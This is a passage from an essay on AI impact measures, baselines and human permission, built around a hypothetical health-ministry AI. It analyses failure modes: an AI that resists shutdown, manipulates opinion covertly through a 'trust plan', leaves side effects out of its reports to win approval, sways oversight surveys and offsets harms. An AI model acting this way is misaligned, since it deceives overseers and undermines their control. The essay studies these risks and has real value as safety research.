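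Chaotic effects can also prevent an AI from acting. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving about, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If only atypical actions have chaotic effects, a heavy penalty on them barely restricts the AI. If moving about has chaotic effects too, the AI must either stay still or work under a penalty so light that it may also permit real harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because an AI with a powerful physics engine foresees more of the differences it will cause.

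Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities could help with both problems. Suppose a city has a 2 per cent chance of a hurricane this autumn. The AI's ordinary activity will alter the weather, but if the AI can't foresee how, the chance stays at 2 per cent. Deliberately trying to cause a hurricane might raise it to 90 per cent. Lindner and colleagues found the idea promising, but in 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned it into a working method.

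Yudkowsky objected that the penalty would then depend on what the AI happened to know. If it released a poison without knowing who would swallow it, each person's chance of harm might barely change. A designer could fix this by adding the total number of poisonings to the list of variables, where the release would show up clearly. But the designer would think of that variable only because poisoning matters to people. Without that concern, the designer would have to rely on a long, arbitrary list happening to include a similar variable.

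### Putting the world back

An AI that has to cure cancer with the least possible change might count annual deaths among the quantities to keep steady. The cure would lower that number, so the AI could reduce its measured impact by killing other people. This is an extreme form of offsetting, which an initial inaction baseline encourages.

Krakovna at first preferred the stepwise inaction baseline because it removes the incentive, but she explained on AXRP why she had changed her mind. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping would incur a penalty for closing it, because once the door is open, the baseline includes an open door. An AI that had built a nuclear power plant would incur a similar penalty for cleaning up the pollution.

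Krakovna now leans towards using the initial inaction baseline and describing the task more carefully to prevent bad offsetting. In an early version of her vase experiment, the agent learnt to put the vase back on the belt and collect the reward for rescuing it again. An agent rewarded for every moment the vase stayed whole would have no reason to do that, or to let the vase break at the end.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding the agent for the finished state is enough. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it overlook any harm that follows. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

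Their own suggestion is to draw a graph of causes and effects. The agent must leave alone whatever follows from the goal, but may offset anything else. A cancer cure leads to fewer deaths, so the agent may not undo that reduction, whereas an open door does not follow from having bought the food, so the agent may close it. This handles both examples well, but it requires a reliable causal graph, which nobody has for a society. It also protects the bad consequences of a goal as firmly as the good ones. If high vaccine uptake led people to stop washing their hands, the ministry's AI would have to leave that alone too.

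An AI could go further and keep the whole world on its expected course. Yudkowsky imagines one that edits its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done if the AI had never acted. Another installs a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. In the most extreme case, the AI spreads across the galaxies to keep everything in them as it would have been without the AI.

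The ministry's weekly messages would set off arguments in families, newspapers and parliament. A sufficiently capable AI could lower its measured impact by steering each argument back towards the one people would have had without it. The culture would have hardly changed by that measure, even though the AI would be controlling it.

AUP has a partial defence, since it would penalise the AI for gaining the power to steer a parliament. Measures that only compare the state of the world with a baseline lack this defence.

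### Pink cars

Suppose people tell an AI to paint all cars pink and otherwise leave the world alone. Drivers will notice the new colour, and nobody wants the AI to interfere with their eyesight to prevent this. A designer might therefore allow every effect that follows from the cars being pink. But Yudkowsky points out that if the AI used paint made of self-replicating nanomachines, which keep copying themselves after the cars are finished, their spread would also follow from the paint job.

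The table gives some of his examples, with the verdict that he expects people to reach.

| Task | Further consequence | Should it count against the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Paint cars with ordinary paint | Drivers gasp | No |
| Paint cars with nanomachines | The machines consume some bystanders | Yes |
| Cure cancer | Hospitals lose income and the population grows | No |
| Shut down a nuclear plant | Radioactivity escapes | Yes |

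The size of a change alone can't determine the entries in the last column. A cure for cancer would change the world's population by far more than the deaths of a few bystanders would. People fill in the column easily because they know which consequences they would mind, but a measure that used the same test would measure how bad the consequences are rather than how large they are.

To avoid this, Yudkowsky considers a test that exempts only the typical consequences of a finished task. Most ways of painting a car pink cause the owner to notice, and very few cause machines to replicate, so the test would exempt only the first effect. But shutting down a nuclear plant might typically release some radioactivity, and people would want the AI to release as little as it could, regardless of how much is typical.

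A short list of exemptions may be enough for a narrow task. The designers of a cancer cure could allow patients to feel better, live longer and use more resources, and then penalise all other effects. This brings in human values, but far fewer than a full list of harms would. For more open-ended inventions, even the good consequences are hard to list. Filan's example on AXRP was an AI that invents the internet, which people then use in all kinds of ways. Krakovna agreed that such effects are hard to separate from side effects and called the problem open. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with several tasks ahead of it would gain by persuading its programmers to exempt more effects.

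The ministry could easily exempt lower infection rates and busier clinics. It would be harder to decide whether to exempt the decline of the village healers, because some citizens would call it progress and others a loss, and whoever wrote the list of exemptions would have to take a side.

The AI could instead report its largest expected effects to human operators and let them decide. The measure would then only have to rank effects well enough for people to see the important ones. Yudkowsky suggested this as a fallback but worried about the workload. He imagined ten people who could each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440 checks. If the AI ranked a catastrophe thousandth, they would never reach it. The loss of a festival in a few villages would probably also rank low on a list sorted by size.

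One reader of Yudkowsky's list thought that designers should skip the definition and train an AI to predict which changes people would object to. An AI that understood "big change" could use a change's size as a clue to its importance. If 1 per cent of big changes were important, for example, it could assume at least a 1 per cent risk for each one, and so do no worse than with a separate impact measure. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might learn a peculiar version of "important" from its examples and fail when it gained new options. Lindner and colleagues suggest keeping the measure but having the AI ask its designer for guidance when the score is high.

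### One change or three

Even if everyone agreed on which facts mattered, the number of changes would depend on the words used to describe them. The philosopher David Miller found this problem in the 1970s while working on truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), there are eight planets, so the claim that there are nine is false but much closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion.

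Counting the properties a theory gets wrong seems a natural way to measure its error. *Truthlikeness* (Oddie 1996), another encyclopedia article, explains Miller's objection to this with an example in which the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The weather could also be described with the terms "hot", "hot if and only if rainy" and "hot if and only if windy". The second term is true when it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and the third works the same way.

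| Weather | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Hot if and only if rainy | Hot if and only if windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cold, rainy, windy | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cold, dry, still | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If only the temperature drops, one ordinary term changes (hot), but all three alternative terms do. If the weather turns cold, dry and still, all three ordinary terms change, but only one alternative term does. Both vocabularies describe the weather completely. The alternative terms look artificial because they are built from the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones can also be built from them. Someone who grew up with the alternative terms could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if (hot if and only if rainy)", treating the part in brackets as a single basic word.

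Oddie notes that the same argument applies to similarity and change in general, and he replies that some properties are more fundamental than others. Barnes instead uses approximate causal explanation to define a kind of scientific progress that does not depend on the choice of language. Both replies are fairly persuasive for the weather. A thermometer responds to heat and a rain gauge to rain, but nobody could check "hot if and only if rainy" without information about both.

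The fundamental properties of a culture are harder to find. Suppose old people, young people and newcomers all attend a village festival. One researcher records whether each group attends. Another, who studies how well the village holds together, records whether the old attend and whether each of the other two groups does the same as the old. If the ministry's messages keep only the old people at home, the first researcher counts one change and the second counts three. If everyone stops going, the first counts three and the second counts one.

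An AI that minimised the second researcher's count would therefore end the festival rather than divide the village over it. Neither researcher's terms are contrived. Someone who loved the festival would probably choose the first researcher's terms, while someone who feared a divided village might choose the second's.

Combining the two sets produces a tie. Together they contain five different variables, because both include the attendance of the old, and three of the five change in either case. To break the tie, a designer would have to decide which variables deserve more weight. A list of a billion variables might still show that an AI had seized the country, but it would help much less in choosing between two modest plans that change a culture in different ways.

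Measures based on options have a version of the same problem. Relative reachability averages over states, so its result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If a model had a thousand states for the ways a festival could go and one for "no festival", the measure would put great weight on keeping the festival. On AXRP, Krakovna accepted that human preferences could enter an impact measure through its representation of the world, as here, or through the weights it gives to different options.

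### Value-free, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the most general claim against a simple core in 2018, in response to Turner's first account of AUP. He argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, be able to prevent every catastrophe, and leave the AI enough freedom to do useful work all at once. Krakovna had his argument in mind when she answered Filan's question about the hurricane.

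Any two of the three properties, being value-free, safe and useful, are easy to combine. If the task is worth at most 1 point, a penalty of 1.01 for everything except inaction is value-free and safe, but the AI never does anything. Shah observed that this absurd penalty met nearly all the criteria Turner had proposed for a good measure, because none of them required the AI to be useful. Setting the penalty to zero is value-free and lets the AI do useful work, but the AI may also cause a catastrophe. A designer who knew exactly what people valued could make the AI both safe and useful, but wouldn't need a value-free measure.

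Shah doubts that anyone can have all three because the same act may be harmless or catastrophic depending on what people want. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A value-free measure gives AlphaGo the same score whatever people value, so it must either forbid the program where it is harmless or permit it where it is catastrophic.

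Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions have equal output, but one releases 10 tonnes of poison and the other releases 50 tonnes of oxygen. The AI chooses the poison at any positive penalty weight, unless the weight is so high that it closes the plant. The same penalty would discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost. AUP can avoid such errors if a designer chooses auxiliary goals that reflect the difference between poison and oxygen, but Lindner and colleagues regard choosing those goals as an unsolved problem of the same kind.

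Turner thought Shah's conclusion was premature. Several problems with impact measures had looked impossible until someone solved them, and people can easily assume a problem has no solution because they don't see one. One critic of Turner's write-up later conceded that the work had gone far beyond what he had thought possible.

Turner also argued that AUP would respond to human values without having to learn them. If people dislike what an AI is doing, they may switch it off, which changes what it can achieve and so raises its penalty. Shah welcomed this effect but replied that the more a designer relies on it, the less value-free the measure becomes. The effect also depends on people noticing what the AI is doing, so it would do little to discourage the trust plan.

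Shah said he had not proved his claim, and the AlphaGo example depends on a preference that hardly anyone has. People with very different values would nearly all count extinction or permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, so a measure aimed at those outcomes could perhaps ignore most of what people disagree about. People disagree much more about whether the end of a festival or the rise of a new political party is a loss, so Shah's argument is stronger when the aim is to protect a culture.

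### Low impact and low side effects

Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, distinguishes two aims that the word "gentle" tends to blur. Suppose an AI is working on a cure for cancer and the surface of Venus warms by one degree. If the designers want low side effects, they can ignore the warming, because people would gladly accept it in exchange for the cure. If they want low impact, the warming should alarm them, because only an immensely powerful AI could heat a planet, so the attempt to contain it must have failed. The temperature of Venus deserves a large weight in a measure of low impact because nobody cares about it and almost nothing an ordinary AI does should affect it.

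The distinction explains how both sides can be partly right. A measure that ignores human values may still be good at detecting dangerous power. But to measure whether a plan's side effects will spoil something people cherish, designers need some knowledge of what people cherish.

Asking an AI for low side effects creates a danger that asking for low impact does not. A low-impact AI can always match its baseline by doing nothing. The baseline for low side effects is more like a world without cancer in which nothing terrible has happened, and the AI may have no way to reach it. If it can't, it must choose how its world will differ from that baseline. Armstrong imagines an AI that takes control of everybody's brain. It incurs a small penalty for the metal in people's heads, then directs their behaviour so that everything else comes out close to the ideal.

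A separate impact penalty may still be useful if designers have to learn human values anyway. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested that people would find an AI's objective easier to understand if one part of it dealt explicitly with low impact, even if the AI had learnt that part from human preferences. She wasn't certain that learning to limit impact would be easier than learning values in general.

The AI might also learn some of those preferences without asking anyone. Lindner and colleagues describe a method that Shah and others published in 2019. It assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so the AI can infer from the world's current state which features they care about. A festival that has survived for centuries takes effort to organise, so its survival is evidence that somebody values it, even if the AI's designers have never heard of it.

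However, the world also contains many things that nobody chose, such as traffic jams and diseases, and others that suit only the people who had the power to arrange them. The ministry's AI would find a country where villages hold old festivals and 30 per cent of people are unvaccinated. Both may have lasted for years, and the AI would have to work out that the ministry wants to change only the vaccination rate.

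## The case for permission and correction at each step instead of a limit on size

An AI that can't tell which features of a society people want to keep could ask them. Some people would rely on this instead of measuring the size of a change. In their view, a step is safe if the people it affects can see it, refuse it and reverse it. If the ministry's messages were emptying the village festivals, the villagers would notice and complain, and the AI would stop, even if nobody had listed festivals beforehand as something to protect.

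A small step can be harder to correct than a large one. Moving one clinic up a referral list is a small step, but patients never hear about it, so they can't object. Although the vote on the mandate is a much larger step, people can read the bill, argue against it and elect a parliament that will repeal it.

| Plan | Can people see it? | Can they refuse it? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
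| Mandate | Yes | As voters, though a losing minority must comply | The law, but not the vaccinations |
| Messages | Each person sees only their own | Yes, if the ministry lets them opt out | Partly, as opinions fade |
| Trust plan | Hardly | No | Hardly |

The mandate does well by this standard, although the ministry asked for "the least dramatic change" and the mandate is the most dramatic of the three plans. The unvaccinated might reply that they never agreed to it. "Refuse" can mean that each person has a veto or that a majority does. An individual veto would let one person block any reform in a country of millions, while under majority rule a village can be outvoted and lose its festival. Democracies combine majority decisions with individual rights, and people still argue about the balance, so a designer who gives up measuring impact still has to decide whose permission counts.

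### Why reformers learn more from steps they can correct

The classic argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasts the utopian engineer, who draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds the existing one to match, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst present evils and attacks them one at a time. People who could never agree on an ideal society can often agree that a particular disease or injustice should end.

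Popper was mainly concerned with mistakes. Any reform has consequences that nobody foresaw. If a government changes only its health insurance, it can compare the results with what it expected and correct the scheme. If it changes insurance, schools, farms and courts in the same few years, it can't tell which change caused which result. Rebuilding a society also makes many people's lives worse for a long time, so the planners have to ignore complaints to finish, including some that would have shown them the plan was failing.

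In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper added that the two approaches differ less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises. A large reform can therefore be piecemeal, and by the same reasoning a long series of tiny steps can be utopian. The trust plan's blueprint is a population that believes certain doctors and newspapers. The AI follows it for fifteen years without hearing a complaint, because nobody knows there is anything to complain about.

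The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a similar method in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), a paper on how officials make policy. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose between them, see what happens and choose again. In theory, they would rank all the relevant values, list every possible policy and work out which one serves the values best, but Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem.

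His account suggests a way around the dispute over whether an AI needs a list of human values. A health minister could choose between a plan that reaches 90 per cent vaccine uptake but empties the festivals and one that reaches 88 per cent and leaves them alone, even though she probably couldn't say how many festivals a percentage point of uptake is worth. Her choice supplies the value judgement, so the AI doesn't have to work it out in advance.

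Lindblom also observed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the values behind it. In his example, American liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it because it might reduce union demands for private pensions. An AI that needed approval for the policy wouldn't have to decide whose reason was better.

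He expected most neglected values to find defenders, since in a democracy nearly every important interest has some group watching over it. But he conceded that the method has no built-in protection for values that no group defends. Village healers, for example, may well have no association or lobbyist to defend theirs. He also conceded that the method can miss excellent policies because no chain of small changes leads to them.

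Small steps have other drawbacks. Some changes have to happen all at once, as when all drivers in Sweden switched from the left side of the road to the right on the same night in 1967. A step also has to be large enough for people to learn from it. Suppose the messages raise uptake from 70 to 75 per cent, and the ministry tests them by sending them to 100 people and comparing uptake in that group with uptake among 100 others. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 6 points between groups of that size, so the trial would show very little. The ministry would need about 1,250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. An AI that kept every trial as small as possible would prevent the learning that Popper wanted, and people would go on catching the disease in the meantime.

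### Plans that people can stop halfway

Permission is worth much less if people can't safely withdraw it. AI safety researchers call a plan abortable if, at every point, the AI has a second plan ready that ends the first and leaves little impact from the two together. For example, an AI that painted cars with self-replicating nanomachines would give each machine a quiet self-destruct button. As a condition, this is

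Impact(the plan up to step t, then the abort plan) ≤ L, for every t

where L is the largest impact that people will accept from a cancelled plan.

Aborting a plan can take more than stopping it. Suppose the vaccine needs two doses. If the ministry halts the programme between them, thousands of people may wrongly believe they have full protection. In an abortable version, the clinic sets aside each person's second dose before giving the first. The AI can easily stop sending the messages, but it can't take back letters it has already sent, so it might prepare a correction in case one of its claims turns out to be wrong.

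The trust plan becomes harder to abort every year. In the first month, the AI could restore the old search results. After ten years, it would have to persuade people to doubt sources they had come to rely on, which would take another influence campaign.

The condition for an abortable plan still includes a measure of impact, which is difficult to define. People could instead judge for themselves whether a cancelled plan would leave the country in an acceptable state, but they would have to do so before the first step and would probably rely on the AI's own prediction.

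An AI that needs permission to act can still be very capable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as something designers can set separately from capability. For example, they can give a very capable agent little autonomy by requiring it to consult its user before every action.

But a capable optimiser has a reason to describe its plans selectively. Suppose the messages are worth 80 points to the AI if the ministry approves them and nothing if it refuses. If the AI describes all the side effects, the ministry has a 60 per cent chance of approving, so the expected score is 48. If the AI leaves out the effect on the village healers, the chance rises to 90 per cent and the expected score to 72. A rule that only requires the AI to ask first allows this omission. The AI must therefore also be required to be honest, or somebody else must be able to check its account.

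### A superintelligence that waits

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, argues that designers could probably build a superintelligent AI that waits for people's approval, even though a system far more intelligent than people might see little point in waiting. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Schwitzgebel accepts that the danger is significant, but thinks people could reduce it by making such systems humble, cautious and multilateral.

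A humble AI takes seriously the chance that someone less knowledgeable is right. Schwitzgebel compares it to a professor who could easily out-argue a student about Kant but still allows that the student may have understood a passage better. A cautious AI takes a small step, pauses to see what happens and how others react, and then reassesses. Before acting, a multilateral AI seeks support from people and from other AIs with different designs or goals, without manipulating them.

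Schwitzgebel's case for waiting starts from a fault he sees in standard theories of rational choice. If everyone should bring about whatever outcome they calculate to be best, each person gets to decide for the whole world. When one person can bring about an outcome alone, a single dissenter can impose it on the 99 per cent who think it is a mistake.

Suppose ten AIs consider a harmful plan, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one carries it out is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If six of the ten have to agree, the chance falls to about 3 in a million. Both figures hold only if the AIs' mistakes are independent. Ten copies of the same model would probably make the same mistake, so some of the AIs should have different designs.

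Schwitzgebel cites Edmund Burke as a precedent, who responded to the French Revolution by defending imperfect institutions that had lasted. Schwitzgebel argues that a superintelligence would need this kind of caution no less than people do, even though it can foresee more, at least in a world with several such systems. To predict what another superintelligence will do, an AI might have to carry out all of the other system's reasoning itself, and if both are already using their full capacity, neither can do that in time.

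His other precedent is Daoism. He imagines a superintelligence that values human life as a nature lover values wild animals, and mostly leaves people alone. Jared Harris, commenting on the essay, worried that such an AI could slide into invisible manipulation, like the leader in the Daoist saying whose people believe they did everything themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The trust plan is this kind of leadership. It disturbs nobody, so an AI that was cautious only about disruption might choose it. A multilateral AI would have to put the plan to the public first, and the public would probably reject it.

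Schwitzgebel accepts that a cautious AI will often not do what it thinks is best, and that waiting can do harm. If the AI were right that a faster vaccination campaign would save 10,000 lives, some of those people would die while it sought support. His essay gives designers a goal, but he doesn't describe how to train an AI to have these traits.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build the leading AI models now publish instructions that combine permission with restraint. The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires a model that carries out long tasks to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, how much time, money or data it may use, and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes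 a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit and asks the user to confirm them.

The model may not leave the scope without approval, even if that seems best for the user. Every scope includes a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the model passes work to a subagent (a second system that acts on its behalf), the subagent must obey the same limits and any request to stop.

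Within the scope, OpenAI wants the model to prefer methods that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users and, where possible, "easily reversible". If a user asks it to clear out old promotional e-mails, the model should offer to archive them instead of deleting them. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup, do a trial run or write down how to limit the damage.

OpenAI also warns that repeated requests about trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". This is a serious problem for step-by-step permission, because an AI that writes to a million people every week can't ask about each letter. The ministry would have to approve a general policy, and that single approval would cover millions of steps.

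OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of models' abilities, and some smaller edits, but mention no change to the rules on scope or side effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had described the same balance, in which a model fills in missing details on its own but carefully controls its effects on the real world.

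Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement than on procedures. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), its main statement of how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks Claude to consider how severe, reversible and widespread a possible harm would be. It doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if a user asks for them. It gives the highest priority to Claude not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

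Anthropic also sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing to act. But Anthropic rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and it counts unnecessary questions during simple tasks as a fault. Many impact measures, by contrast, assign inaction a penalty of zero.

Anthropic asks Claude to avoid damaging social structures that support "good collective discourse, decision-making, and self-government". To judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether they are acting openly. The trust plan would fail at least the last of these tests. A mandate that an elected parliament debated and passed would probably satisfy all of them. OpenAI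 has similarly committed not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

Anthropic is also concerned about very small influences, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society". Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy for all of them. It proposes this mainly for requests that a few people might misuse, but the exercise also applies to slow cultural influence. A slight preference for clinics over healers may change a country's habits if it recurs in millions of conversations, even if it does no harm in any one of them.

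Neither company requires a model to get permission from everyone its work affects. The person or business using the model gives permission. If the ministry approved the messages, the villagers would have no say, and their festivals would depend on how much weight the model gave to people outside the conversation.

### Whether models follow these instructions

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and promises to be open about this, for example in its models' system cards.

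Even rare lapses could add up in a large programme. Suppose a model exceeds its scope in one task out of 1,000. If the ministry gave it 50,000 tasks, it would do so about 50 times.

An AI that never exceeded its approved scope could still slowly influence society. It could do nothing but send the letters the ministry had authorised and still change what a generation believes about medicine.

### When people accept every step and regret the result

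The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case in which a person agrees to every step and ends up in terrible pain. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000, so close together that he can't feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting in exchange for $10,000, but he may never turn it down again. At the start of each week he may briefly try other settings, so he knows how the higher ones feel.

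Each week the man can gain $10,000 without noticing any increase in pain. If he always accepts, he ends up with $10 million and in such agony that he would give back all the money to return to where he started. Nobody deceives him, and he could refuse at any time.

A defender of permission can reply that the man can't reverse his steps. If he could turn the dial down and return the money, he would presumably do so long before he reached 1,000. But most social changes also become harder to reverse as they accumulate. A village whose last healer has died without training a successor can't easily recover the healer's knowledge, much as the man can't turn the dial down.

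The man can see his mistake more easily if he also compares each setting with the one he started from. Suppose he rates his pain from 0 to 10, and his average rating rises evenly from 0 to 10 across the dial. Each week then adds 0.01, which he can't feel. After two years his average rating is a full point higher than at the start, and comparing those two settings might reveal the increase. Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there.

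A group can have a similar problem even if each person takes only a few steps. The economist Alfred Kahn described an example in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). Ithaca, New York, had a passenger railway that ran in all weathers. Many travellers used it in bad weather but preferred to drive, fly or take the bus in good weather. The railway earned too little and closed its passenger service. Each traveller had decided only how to make a particular trip, and nobody had asked the town whether it wanted to keep the railway.

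Kahn suggested asking residents how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. Suppose the railway loses $30,000 a year and 1,000 residents would each pledge an extra $40 to have a train available in snowstorms. Their $40,000 would more than cover the loss. Ticket sales don't show this, because a resident who drives on a sunny day pays nothing for the security of knowing the train is there.

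The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Owners and officials had converted hundreds of small plots in separate decisions. Nobody had planned the overall loss, and the public might well have voted to protect the marshes.

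The festivals could end in the same way. Each villager who goes to the clinic with a cough instead of to the healer chooses freely, and could go back to the healer next time. But the healers gradually lose their patients and move away, leaving nobody to lead the festivals. The villagers can see, refuse and reverse each step they take themselves, but nobody gives them a chance to decide on the combined effect.

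People may also stop noticing a loss because they forget how things used to be. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats those as normal too. A large loss can look moderate because each generation sees only part of it.

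Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found evidence of this in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), for which they interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. The survey relied on memory, and old people may exaggerate the catches of their youth, but the difference is large.

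The stepwise inaction baseline builds this kind of forgetting into an AI. The baseline already includes everything the AI did before its latest step, so the comparison never measures how much the country has changed since the AI began.

### Reviewing the whole distance as well as the last step

Supporters of permission can answer these cases by adding a second question to each review. People would decide whether they accept the latest step and whether they accept the total change since the start. In Ithaca, the second question would have been whether to keep the railway. For the man with the dial, it would have been whether he preferred his present setting, with the money, to a setting of 0 without it.

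The starting point has to stay on record. Before the first letter goes out, the ministry could survey whom people trust, count the festivals and healers, and store the results in an archive the AI can't alter. Suppose the AI's influence then raises trust in certain news sources by 2 percentage points a year, and the ministry surveys 1,000 people each year. The margin of error for a difference between two surveys is about 4.4 points. Comparing each survey with the previous year's would probably never reveal the trend, but comparing it with the original would show a rise of about 6 points after three years and 30 after fifteen.

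An AI penalised for every change from the starting state may try to stop the world from changing, like the robot that took the sushi off the belt. Human review doesn't have to cause this, because people can approve a large change they like. But if the AI loses its permission whenever survey results look bad, it has a reason to influence them. Someone else should therefore conduct the surveys, and the AI shouldn't know in advance everything the surveys will cover.

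Quinn's advice about stopping points would also help. The ministry could announce at the start that the programme will end if a fifth of the festivals close, unless parliament votes to renew it. This limit would be fairly arbitrary, as any stopping point would be. It would do little good if officials could raise it slightly whenever the AI came close, since each increase would look small and harmless. Parliament could require a larger majority or a long delay for any change.

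A fixed starting point has its own weakness. Cultures change anyway, so after fifteen years many of the differences will have nothing to do with the AI. The ministry could leave some districts out of the programme and compare them with the rest. That would also preserve working examples of the old way of life, but people in those districts would go without whatever protection the programme gave.

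The archive can't include everything people will later miss. If nobody counts the festivals at the start, no survey will show their decline. Villagers can still complain about a loss that isn't in the archive, which gives permission an advantage over a formula, but only while enough of them remember the festivals. And if the AI has spent years changing people's opinions, they may approve of a result they would have refused at the start.

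The timing of reviews is perhaps the hardest part to get right. If the ministry holds one every five years and the last healer dies in the third year, the villagers can vote to bring the festivals back, but nobody will know how to lead them. Frequent reviews would catch such losses earlier, but people would soon tire of them and approve whatever the AI proposed. A sensible schedule would add reviews just before the steps that are hardest to undo, but someone would have to recognise those steps in advance.

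## Whether limiting each step limits the total

Parliament could forbid the ministry's AI from changing the country by more than a small amount in any one week. An AI that moved public trust by a tenth of that amount every week would never break the rule, however far trust had moved after fifteen years. To limit the total, designers would have to keep a running account of the steps and do the harder job of making sure it included every change that mattered.

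### Four ways to count the same change

Suppose an AI can change a country by 10 units in one step or in 100 steps of 0.1. It could also take the 100 small steps and then reverse them, leaving the country as it would have been without the AI's actions.

| Rule | One step of 10 | 100 steps of 0.1 | 100 steps of 0.1, then 100 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no step larger than 1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
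| Add up the steps | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Add up the squares of the steps | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Compare the result with the initial inaction baseline | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A cap on each step prevents sudden changes but allows any total. An AI that took 100,000 steps of 0.1 units each would change the country by 10,000 units without exceeding the cap.

Penalising the square of each step's size discourages large steps, because doubling a step quadruples its penalty. But if an AI spreads a change of size D over n equal steps, the total penalty is n × (D/n)², or D²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. An AI minimising the penalty would therefore split the change into as many steps as it could. With a square-root penalty, it would make the whole change at once, because a change of size 10 would incur a penalty of about 3.2 in one step and about 32 in 100 equal steps.

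If the penalty simply adds up the size of each change, the AI has no reason to split its work into smaller steps. Turner noted that under AUP, which penalises changes in how well an AI could achieve other goals, splitting an action never lowers the total penalty. If an action raises one of the AI's abilities by 3 and then lowers it by 2, the penalty is 1 for the whole action and 5 for the two parts judged separately. This protection fails if the measure is too coarse to register each step. For example, if it ignores changes below 0.2, 100 steps of 0.1 add up to a penalty of zero.

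Even an accurate sum doesn't limit the total unless someone sets a maximum. If the AI gained 0.3 points towards its goal from each week of messages and lost 0.2 in penalties, it would gain a net 0.1 points a week by continuing for as long as the ministry let it.

The initial inaction baseline measures the difference people probably care about most, between the country they have and the country they would have had if the AI had never acted. Its weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that it rewards offsetting.

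### Charging a step for what follows it

Researchers adopted the stepwise inaction baseline mainly to remove the incentive for offsetting. Turner also disliked that the actual world moves further from the initial inaction baseline over time, and he compared the two to lines that are not parallel. With the initial baseline, the ministry's AI would, after fifteen years, be trying to preserve the opportunities of a country that had never existed. The stepwise baseline is also easier to compute because it needs only the previous state of the world, while the initial baseline requires simulating everything that would have happened since the AI began.

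To catch delayed effects, designers use inaction rollouts, the forward projections in which the system stays inactive. One rollout starts from the world after the AI's latest action, and the other starts from the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give each starting state s a rollout value:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k V(s_k)

Here s_k is the state k steps into the rollout, V is the value of a state by whatever standard the measure uses, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The penalty depends on the difference between the two rollout values.

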